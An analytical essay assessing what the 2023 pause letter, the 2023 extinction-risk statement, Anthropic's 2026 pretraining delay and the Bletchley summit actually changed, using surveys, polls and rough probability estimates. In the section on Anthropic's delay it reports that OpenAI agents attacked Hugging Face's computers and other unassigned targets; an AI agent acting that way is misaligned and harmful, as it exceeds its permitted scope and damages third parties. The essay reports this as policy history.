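A year after the letter, the Institute's executive director, Aguirre (2024), wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the AI companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up. An organiser has little reason to understate the letter's success, so this admission is good evidence. The companies' own announcements support it. On 10 May 2023, within the proposed six-month pause, Google said that it was training Gemini, a family of models. That December, it presented the largest version as better than GPT-4 on most standard tests. This was the kind of training the signatories wanted stopped.

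OpenAI looks like an exception, since on a literal reading of the letter it was doing what the signatories had asked. At an MIT event in April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked about the letter and said an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). In May he told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to start training it within the next six months.

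However, there are good reasons to doubt that the letter caused this. Altman was correcting a claim in a draft of the letter, so by his account OpenAI was already not training GPT-5 while the organisers were still writing. He also said that OpenAI had waited six months between training GPT-4 and releasing it, so the gap between large training runs began around September 2022. There was also a technical reason for the gap to continue, since Altman had begun to argue that developers would no longer progress by building ever larger models (Meyer, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*).

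Altman's response also suggests that the letter didn't change OpenAI's plans. If he had delayed GPT-5 because of the letter, he could have pleased thousands of critics by saying so, but instead he complained that it lacked "technical nuance". Suppose we start with a 10% probability that the letter changed OpenAI's plans, and that Altman had a 30% chance of responding this way if it did and a 60% chance if it didn't. His response then lowers the probability to about 5%. These numbers are rough guesses, but it is hard to find plausible ones that make it likely that the letter changed OpenAI's plans.

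The letter may have lengthened a gap between OpenAI's frontier training runs that had already begun. OpenAI didn't announce until May 2024 that it had recently started training its next frontier model. But the time needed to build larger computers could also explain the delay. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* quotes him as saying that the company was meanwhile building other things on top of GPT-4, and that these had safety issues the letter had left out.

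Some signatories were building AI models. Elon Musk had incorporated an AI company, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the letter. In April he told Fox News that he would build TruthGPT, a rival to ChatGPT. He publicly announced the company as xAI in July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

Musk didn't break the terms of the letter, because xAI's own tests placed the first Grok model below GPT-4. But he added a competitor to what the letter called an "out-of-control race". He may have wanted time to catch up, or he may have sincerely wanted a pause and decided to compete if he couldn't have one. His conduct fits both explanations, and it doesn't show that the letter led him to found xAI, since the company already existed.

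In Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, attributed the failure to competition between companies. A company that paused alone would lose ground to competitors, perhaps less careful ones, so even a well-meaning company might doubt that pausing would do any good. Hendrycks concluded that someone outside the companies would have to make them all stop together. The letter's organisers had seen this problem, so they wanted the pause to include all key actors and governments to step in if the companies didn't agree. But the organisers had no way to assure one company that the others would stop too, and no government provided that assurance.

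### Why people signed

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports why early signatories signed the letter. Almost none of those who responded had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and several thought it was the wrong thing to ask for. Struckman and Kupiec, both MIT students, emailed the first hundred signatories who had public addresses, plus nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through conversations and the rest through online forms.

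Many signatories also disagreed with the letter's reasoning. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole text. A large majority did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe. They worried more about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud, weapons or the power of a few companies. They shared a belief that AI development was moving too fast and that the free market could not be left to manage it.

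Most hoped the letter would make other people act. Some wanted regulators to move sooner, and others wanted the public to pay attention. Another hope was that it would give developers an excuse to be careful. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought it gave companies "some cover" and believed they had slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know whether they would otherwise have gone faster. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that people with a chance to build human-level AI would let a group of researchers get in their way. Google's work on Gemini fits Perilli's view better, but Reiner's claim is about a small change in speed, and outsiders can't see the schedules they would need to test it.

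Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a university course, and only about a quarter of the people they emailed took part. Those who replied may have had more to say, or more doubts, than those who didn't. Most of the conversations took place in late April and early May, when the letter was already famous and no company had paused, so some people may have remembered their original hopes differently. Despite these limits, the 31,810 signatures clearly can't be treated as a count of people who wanted a moratorium, still less of experts who expected AI to cause extinction.

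The study also makes it more credible that the fallback claim describes a real goal. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who signed, told Analytics India Magazine that the signatories had proposed six months "for concreteness, to get the discussion going". If that was the purpose, it is fairer to judge the letter by its effect on public debate.

### Whether the letter started the debate

The organisers have made large claims about that effect. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) says the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and lists events since then, including hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI Act. Six months later, Aguirre added Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the European Parliament's vote for the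 Act.

This praise is weak evidence because it comes from the organisers. The Institute also doesn't claim that the letter caused any particular item on these lists. It presents them as coming after the letter and leaves readers to infer a connection. The letter could not have prompted the AI Act or the move to cover general-purpose AI in it, because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and EU governments had added general-purpose AI to their version by December 2022. The letter could at most have affected how strict the rules for such models became.

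Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, was much less positive in his contribution to the six-month review. He wrote that there had been a lot of talk and many photo opportunities but "not enough action", and that no new laws had passed. His assessment counts for more because it went against his own interests as a signatory and those of the publisher. But it was early, written five weeks before Biden signed his order.

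The claim that the letter made halting AI development a mainstream topic has much better support than the claim that it started the conversation about AI risk. The second claim is too strong, because newspapers were already writing about AI every day after ChatGPT's release.

Several people mentioned the letter by name in their responses. On 29 March, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, argued in Time that six months was far too short and that the pause should be worldwide and indefinite. The next day, a reporter read from his essay at a White House press briefing. Each of these steps can be traced to the one before. Without the letter, Yudkowsky would still have held his views, but he would have had no six-month proposal to answer, and Time might not have invited him to write that week.

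The strongest evidence from lawmakers that the pause letter had an effect is an open letter of 17 April by twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act. They cited the pause letter and shared some of its concerns, though they found parts of it alarmist. They promised rules for powerful general-purpose AI and asked President Biden and the head of the European Commission to call a global summit. The promise probably owes little to the pause letter, because these members were already negotiating such rules. The public call for a summit is more likely to have been a response to it, since the call was new and came less than three weeks after the pause letter made the news.

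In other cases, the letter mostly gave people an occasion to promote something they already wanted. The Future of Life Institute reports that UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, used the letter to urge governments to move faster on its 2021 AI ethics principles. In the same week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The group's head had signed the letter, so he and the organisers may simply have been reacting to the same models. Ian Hogarth, an investor who also signed, became chair of Britain's AI taskforce in June, but ministers might well have picked him without the letter because he was already prominent in the field.

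Polls offer little evidence of whether the letter changed public opinion. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited a finding that 80% of Americans didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves, but one poll taken after the letter can't show a change. Polls on the pause itself found more Americans in favour than against, but there was no earlier poll on a six-month pause to compare them with. The Pew Research Center did repeat a more general question, and the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. However, ChatGPT's spread, GPT-4's release, the pause letter and the May extinction statement all fell between those two polls, so they can't isolate the letter's effect.

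Counts of articles or web searches have the same problem over a shorter period. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, newspapers reported the letter on 29 March, and Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 31 March. A jump in attention to AI that spring could have come from any of these events. Measuring the share of AI stories that discussed catastrophe would help, because GPT-4 alone would have produced mostly stories about what the product could do. But this measure would be less reliable after 1 May, when the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

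Hinton's departure is the best guide to what would have happened without the letter. He had not signed it, since he didn't want to criticise companies publicly while he still worked for one. His departure would have made front pages anyway, because he was famous and had changed his mind. Three days after the news broke, the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House, and Altman's Senate hearing followed within two weeks. Officials must have planned some of this before Hinton spoke. Still, catastrophic risk would probably have become a major news story by early May without the letter.

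On that view, the letter brought the wider debate forward by about a month. It may have done somewhat more, because journalists who had covered the letter were more ready to treat Hinton's warning as part of a pattern, and the New York Times mentioned the letter in its report. An extra month could have been valuable if a government had been about to make a decision, but no decision in April 2023 clearly depended on it. But the letter deserves most of the credit for putting a specific moratorium on training in front of lawmakers, because nothing else that spring would obviously have done so.

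### Anthropic's delay in 2026

More than three and a half years after the letter, one leading company postponed a large training run. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. He said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match human values and intentions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough.

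This delay resembles the 2023 proposal but meets few of its terms. It is public, but it binds only one company, lasts about a quarter as long, and can't be verified by outsiders. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. The post adds that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The filing makes it more believable that the company moved the date, and it also means the decision came before the November essay.

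Amodei knew about the 2023 letter, but what he has written about it counts against a connection. In September, Amodei (2026) linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and wrote that slowing down "made little sense back then". He thought the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have learned little from them in the extra time. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

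He gave two reasons for changing his mind, both from 2026. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had attacked the computers of the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said this breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. Kahn (2026) says the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's pause therefore has an obvious cause unrelated to the letter. The same incident helps to explain Anthropic's delay, although Amodei said that no specific incident prompted it.

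Amodei has a reason to say that a pause would have been pointless in 2023, because Anthropic kept developing models that year. He also still rejects the word "pause" and calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". But the letter probably didn't persuade him, since he took three years to act and did so only after two new dangers had emerged.

An indirect link is more plausible. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (Fist and Khan) describes an open letter from the summer of 2026 in which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic wrote that some of its senior leaders and many of its staff had signed, according to Fortune (2026). The 2023 letter may have made it easier for employees to talk about slowing down, or given them a model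 to copy. Showing this would require drafts or testimony from the 2026 letter's organisers. The resemblance alone is weak evidence, since open letters are a common way to campaign and the new dangers gave staff plenty of reason to write one.

Even a real delay may have very little effect on risk. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining by at least 42 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median estimate that the decision postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Research at Anthropic continues while pretraining waits, so the company doesn't fall behind by the full 42 days.

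The group expects more from another of Anthropic's promises, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones, because this slows the research itself. Keeping that promise throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

The ratio for Anthropic can't be applied to 2023, because AI did far less of the research then and the signatories wanted every leading lab to stop at once. But they too asked for a halt to large training runs, not to research. If every lab had complied, engineers could have spent the six months improving their methods and preparing the next run, so the pause would probably have delayed dangerous capabilities by less than six months.

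## The May 2023 statement on extinction risk

The people who signed the extinction statement didn't ask anyone to do anything, so it can't be faulted for an unmet request, as the pause letter can. The organisers mainly wanted experts to feel able to express their private beliefs publicly. Politicians then quoted the statement and pollsters asked the public about it, so there is considerable evidence about its effects, though not all of it is useful.

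### The sentence and the people who signed it

The statement is one 22-word sentence that places the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers were among the first signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, so pranksters could not add names as they had to the pause letter.

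Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was short so that it could unite experts who disagreed about the exact dangers and remedies, and that a list of thirty proposals would have diluted the message. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, gave the less flattering explanation that it appealed to company heads because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next. Both explanations can be true, and in either case a signature reveals little about what the signatory would support. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign, and so could someone who puts it at 50% and wants to close the labs.

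### Common knowledge

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was also meant to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared the concern, according to its preamble. When the center announced the statement, it said it hoped to move extinction risk further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can express without seeming extreme.

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. Suppose forty of a hundred researchers privately fear a catastrophe. Each of the forty would speak up if she thought at least twenty colleagues agreed, but each guesses that only five do. Nobody speaks, which seems to confirm their guesses. Then somebody publishes a list of 25 worried colleagues. Each of the forty learns that at least twenty colleagues agree with her, and she knows that the others have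 seen the list too, so she can expect them to speak as well. Sending each of them the same number privately would do less, because none of them would know whether the others had received it.

Hendrycks described the field similarly. He told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". KSL's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning* quotes him as saying that many experts had been "silently speaking among each other".

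If he was right, many researchers were already worried before May 2023, and their colleagues underestimated how many. After the statement, those estimates would have risen and people who hadn't signed would have begun to speak up, while private opinion stayed about the same. If GPT-4 had simply frightened researchers, their private opinions would have changed too.

Some researchers were privately worried about AI before the statement. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, about six months before ChatGPT was released. Of those who took a side, 36% thought AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some of those who disagreed objected only to the comparison with nuclear war and would have agreed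 to milder wording.

Private opinion also seems to have stayed the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares a 2022 survey with one about fourteen months later. In both, the median AI researcher gave a 5% probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so a modest shift could have gone unnoticed. But on a broader question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. If more experts were warning the public by late 2023, it was more likely because worried people were speaking more freely, although some, including Hinton, had changed their minds.

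The idea that researchers misjudged one another has less support. Michael and colleagues asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each item, and some guesses were far off. Respondents expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field, but only 17% did. However, 58% thought that artificial general intelligence, which respondents could define for themselves, should be a significant priority for the field, and guesses on that item were roughly correct. This is evidence against Hendrycks's account, but only weak evidence, because a researcher can take general intelligence seriously without admitting to a fear of extinction.

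Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, seems to have misjudged his peers. He had tweeted that AI researchers most commonly reacted to "prophecies of doom" by "face palming", according to the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave an extinction-level outcome at least a 10% chance. Only 15% of those invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for LeCun's description to be accurate.

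Common knowledge would not have helped everyone who kept quiet. Hinton had held back because he worked for Google, and a list of worried colleagues would not have changed that. For staff at the leading labs, their own bosses' signatures probably mattered most, since an engineer at Google DeepMind risked little by talking about extinction once Hassabis had signed a statement about it. Roose reports that the organisers first approached a few eminent experts and that the statement then reached the labs, where some employees signed it. That order is consistent with common knowledge, with permission from bosses, and with the usual practice of asking famous people first because their names attract others.

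The statement revealed less about the three chief executives' views than Hendrycks implied when he also called it a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. On 24 May, six days before its release, they met Rishi Sunak. Their joint statement with the UK Government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists "existential threats" among the risks discussed. Any increase in openness would have come mostly from less famous researchers. Showing such an increase would require counting how many non-signatories spoke publicly about extinction before and after 30 May.

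### What leaders repeated

Sunak repeated the comparison almost immediately. Speaking to journalists about the statement, he said people would be concerned by reports that AI posed existential risks "like pandemics or nuclear wars", and he wanted to reassure them that the government was looking at this carefully. On 7 June, he told Sky News that "the creators themselves" had talked about risks on that scale, according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023). He used the comparison again at London Tech Week, where he shared a stage with Hassabis. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reports that he answered a question about existential risk by talking first about jobs and misuse.

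Political leaders later quoted the statement verbatim. Von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, read the full sentence to the European Parliament in her annual address on 13 September. Sunak (2023) also read it in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit.

Both leaders repeated the statement's 22 words, which would not happen by chance, and attributed them to experts, so the statement certainly influenced their speeches. Sunak's paraphrases in June are nearly as strong evidence, since he made the same two comparisons within days of the statement and credited them to the people who build AI.

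The quotations are much weaker evidence that the statement influenced policy, because speechwriters look for authorities to quote in support of decisions ministers have already made. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the statement changed any of Sunak's decisions, and that he had a 50% chance of quoting it if it did and a 40% chance if it didn't. His quoting it then raises the probability that it changed a decision from 20% to only 24%.

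The rest of each speech gives little reason for a higher estimate of the statement's effect. Von der Leyen went on to urge quick adoption of the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years before the statement. She also called for a global expert panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change, but the signatories had not asked for one. Sunak said that extinction was not a risk people needed to be "losing sleep over right now" and that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

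Sunak did announce the AI Safety Institute in the same speech, and he said that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers were warning of these risks. That remark is the best evidence that the statement affected policy, though it comes from a politician justifying his own decision. By the 24 May meeting, the government had already set aside £100 million for an AI taskforce and was discussing existential threats with the companies. Without the statement, Sunak could have quoted Hinton or the pause letter, but the three chief executives he had just met had not signed that letter. The statement probably made it easier for him to mention extinction and may have added a little to his reasons for acting.

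A larger effect would be hard to trace because the organisers chose not to propose anything, which left no threshold or other provision for a law to copy. Only private records, such as notes of what ministers said when they chose between options, could show that the statement changed a decision.

### What the public thought

On 2 and 3 June 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled Americans about the statement. It recruited 2,503 adults through an online survey platform, analysed the 2,407 who consented and passed attention checks, and adjusted the results to match the US population by age, education, party and other characteristics. It estimated that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

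As with the pause letter, one poll taken afterwards can't show a change in opinion, since 59% might have agreed in March too, and many people probably would have. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited an earlier poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. The two polls' questions are too different for a direct comparison, but a majority apparently held some such view before the statement came out.

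Rethink Priorities had also run a survey in April, and the apparent rise in concern between April and June may reflect a change in the question's wording rather than in people's opinions. In April, respondents chose from verbal options, and 66% thought it "not at all likely" that AI would cause extinction. In June, respondents gave a percentage chance of extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%.

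One question was the same in both surveys, and the answers hardly changed. The share of people who were not at all worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried a fair amount rose from 21% to 24%. A random June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a random April respondent, where 50% would mean no difference. The statement is therefore unlikely to have had a large immediate effect on everyday worry, and some of the small change may be due to Hinton's departure from Google, which also happened between the surveys.

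Some people rejected the statement for reasons other than thinking AI was safe. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 31.2% of a new sample disagreed with it, and groups the reasons they wrote down. The most common, given by 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more, often climate change. Another 23.4% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it was not a threat yet. Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. That comparison, which politicians liked to quote, may have put off some people who would have accepted a plainer warning.

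Tests of media coverage come closer to measuring cause and effect. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, gave each of seven groups of 50 Americans one article or video about the dangers of AI and asked them the same questions before and after. Depending on the item, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

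The Observatory describes no control group, and participants who had just watched a video about AI could easily guess which answers the researchers hoped for. It also measured the effect immediately, so it may have faded within days. Still, people who pay attention to a warning about extinction probably become more concerned, at least briefly. Fewer people may have paid attention to the statement in May 2023 than one would expect from its famous signatories. CNN complained in its media newsletter on the day of the release that news organisations had treated the statement as "just another headline", and that some major ones had left it off their homepages.

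### Polls that could show a change

To detect an effect on the public, a pollster would need to ask similar samples the same question about extinction every few weeks, starting well before the statement. The Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name three things that could cause human extinction within a century, and 6.9% mentioned AI in December 2022, compared with 12.3% in April 2023. The statement came later, so it can't have caused that rise. A higher figure in June would have been evidence that the statement had an effect only if it exceeded the existing trend.

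The Pew Research Center has asked a broader question over a longer period. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI had jumped to 52% by August 2023 and was still about half in 2024 and 2025, so the increase lasted but concern didn't keep growing. The question isn't about extinction, and Pew's polls are too far apart to isolate the effect of either the statement or the pause letter.

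Surveys of different groups can't show whether concern rose after the statement. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI and extinction gave a median probability of between 40% and 60% before the event began. That is far above the 5% median among AI researchers in 2023, but people who attend an event on extinction are likely to be unusually worried about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 77% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but there is no matching figure from before May 2023.

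### The case that the public did not respond

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public. The paper accepts that the 2023 statement won more attention than any similar effort, but finds "little strong evidence" that such warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. It recommends that campaigners talk about jobs and children instead.

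Trippenbach and colleagues draw part of their evidence from Google searches, which they acknowledge are a limited measure. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter, the statement and the Bletchley summit, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. But Google Trends scales each chart to its highest point, so a large spike in 2025 makes everything before it look flat. People can also worry about a danger without searching for it. The low figures make a mass response to the statement unlikely, but they can't rule out a smaller one.

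They also note that about 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI in polls from both 2023 and 2025. Those polls come from different organisations, the British government and the Seismic Foundation, where two of the paper's four authors work. Steady concern after 2023 also can't show whether concern rose in May of that year. A defender's claim that concern would have fallen without the statement would deserve little weight without evidence, because anyone can say that of any campaign.

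The message test is more careful, but it measures only how messages compare with each other. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw fifteen random sets of four messages, drawn from eighteen on six themes, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best and messages about existential risk did worst, though the latter may still persuade people, as the Observatory's tests suggest. The ranking is useful to a campaigner who has one advertisement to place, but it is poor evidence about what a statement signed by famous scientists did two years earlier.

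Trippenbach and colleagues are probably right that no mass movement followed the statement. But they also observe that elites and institutions mostly decide policy when the public pays little attention to an issue. The statement's clearest effects were on what leaders said, and its organisers' first aim was to change what experts felt able to say. The lack of public mobilisation is weak evidence that the statement failed to influence either group.

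### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Like the May 2023 statement, it was very short, but it also made a demand. It called for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by people from well outside the field, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign this one.

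The company heads' absence from the new statement supports Meyer's suspicion that they signed in 2023 partly because the sentence committed them to nothing. It also made the new statement less useful to a politician who wanted to say, as Sunak had, that the technology's creators were worried. But the new statement could create a different kind of common knowledge. By 2025, everyone in the field knew that Hinton and Bengio feared extinction, but a conservative voter might not have known that Bannon wanted a ban. A pollster could have tested whether that mattered by asking Republicans, before and after the statement, how many other Republicans they thought would support a ban.

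## The Bletchley summit and the summits after it

On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement came out, Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. He had probably decided to hold one before the statement was public. The statement is therefore unlikely to have prompted the summit, even though the UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions the experts' warning near the top.

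### How Britain came to hold a summit

Sunak described how the summit came about in a 2026 episode of Tools and Weapons, *AI's Mythos Moment*, presented by Brad Smith of Microsoft. He says Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei came to Downing Street together and told him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and brought new risks he would have to deal with while in office. Sunak says he told his staff the next morning that world leaders needed a dedicated meeting on AI. He wanted the companies there too, because they, not governments, were building the technology. The Downing Street meeting took place on 24 May 2023, and Sunak remembers asking for a summit within six months, which fits the November date.

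TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which relies partly on two people with knowledge of the meeting, gives a different account. It reports that the visitors were politely discussing the British economy when Sunak surprised them by raising the risks. He asked why they had signed the extinction statement and invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning.

If Britain was already planning a summit, the idea can't have come from the meeting. But TIME's version is hard to reconcile with the dates, since the statement didn't come out until six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, or TIME's sources may have merged several conversations from that spring. The joint statement that the UK Government issued on the day of the meeting describes Britain as "well placed to lead" the international discussion and doesn't mention a summit. This slightly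 favours Sunak's version, though a government might well keep such a plan quiet until other leaders had agreed to come.

Sunak has an interest in his version, which makes the company heads look responsible, because he now advises both Anthropic and Microsoft. But TIME's version would have flattered him more, because in it he raises the risks himself. Ritchie and colleagues report that the company heads argued for a British-led summit. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. The accounts disagree about who said what, but they all describe the companies talking to Sunak about extreme risks that year.

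The extinction statement can't have given Sunak the idea for the summit if he decided on 25 May, but it may have helped him carry the plan through. He recalls that some British officials were nervous about organising an unprecedented summit so quickly, and a warning signed by famous scientists would have helped him win them over. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as in a "state of panic" over the statement when he announced the summit.

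The pause letter's influence is harder to rule out. The European lawmakers who cited it in April called for a global summit, though they didn't address the call to Sunak. The G7 leaders also discussed AI in Hiroshima just before the Downing Street meeting. Sunak therefore had several possible sources for the idea that AI safety needed international talks.

The best-known advisers helped to shape the summit but took up their roles too late to explain the decision to hold it. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black led the preparations as Sunak's representatives. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), the transcript of a hearing on 8 November, Clifford says he had joined the department ten weeks earlier. Ian Hogarth took over the AI taskforce after the summit was announced in June. Advisers who were in Downing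 Street by May could have influenced Sunak privately, but appointment dates can't show whether they did.

The wish for a British role after Brexit helps explain why Sunak responded to a warning about AI by hosting an international summit. It does not explain the timing well, because the wish was years old, and Theresa May and Boris Johnson had both presented Britain as a leader in AI without holding a summit. Sunak also told Smith that he did not want new laws on AI, and a summit let him take the warning seriously without passing any.

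As a rough guess, Britain would have had a one in three chance of holding an AI safety summit in 2023 if the company heads had never pressed Sunak about the risks, and a nine in ten chance if only the extinction statement had been missing. The first figure could be too low, because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei wanted governments to listen and would probably have found another way to reach Sunak if the May meeting had fallen through. Much also depended on Sunak. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, an official letter about his later job, calls him the summit's "driving force". A prime minister less interested in technology might have heard the same warning and asked for a policy paper instead of holding a summit.

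### What the declaration added

Clifford told the MPs that in the summer the organisers would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. They ended up with a declaration signed by 28 countries and the European Union. Two weeks earlier, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) had reported that Sunak was pressing governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". The final text included the word "catastrophic", which is good evidence that the hosts influenced what the other governments signed.

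China's signature is the summit result least likely to have happened otherwise. Sunak says leaving China out would have been easiest, and some Conservative MPs wanted him to. He discussed the invitation with Biden, the US secretary of state and the national security adviser before going ahead. Bradley's *When Rishi met Elon* quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who called it a major achievement to have China and the United States sign the same statement on frontier AI risks.

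Other forums were discussing AI, but none looked likely to produce a joint US–Chinese text on catastrophic AI risk. China isn't in the G7. The United Nations had just announced an advisory body on AI, but Clifford thought the UN usually took a long time. *After the Summit* (Hawes and Hall, 2023) suggests that international collaboration on long-term AI risk did not appear imminent anywhere else. Wendy Hall was a member of the new UN body, so she was in a good position to know. Without Bletchley, there would probably have been no such text in 2023, and quite possibly none in 2024.

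It's much less clear that the declaration changed what anybody did. Clifford told the MPs it created no formal obligations. China took part in the first day and in a ministerial meeting on the second, but not in the session where Western governments and their partners agreed on pre-deployment testing with nine companies. Clifford said the organisers had always planned this because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. He also said China's rules for its own companies were already stricter than any in the West. The declaration therefore gave China little reason to change its conduct at home.

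Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day at Bletchley, argues in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the alternative to the summit was nothing at all, rather than a better summit. He is right that there would have been no other summit, since no other country was competing to host one. But the G7 and the UN would have continued their work, and the White House would still have issued its executive order.

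Martin also suggests that the summit acted as a "forcing function" on the United States, which published the order two days before the summit opened. British and American officials spoke weekly and then daily before the summit, so the Americans knew the date. But the White House was already drafting the order in July, so the summit can have affected its timing at most. Anand Menon, a British political scientist, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that the United States had "cut across the summit" with its own announcements.

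### Company policies and a scientific report

Just before the summit, leading AI companies published their safety policies at the British government's request. The request explains why the policies came out together, but it doesn't show that the companies had adopted any new practices. The company heads had told Sunak in May about voluntary measures they were considering, and seven companies had made their commitments to the White House in July, so most of the practices would probably have existed anyway.

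The summit probably led companies to disclose more of their policies. A company that had not planned to publish its policies would have looked bad if its competitors had published theirs and its chief executive was about to meet the prime minister. A promise that first appeared in October might also have been made because of the summit.

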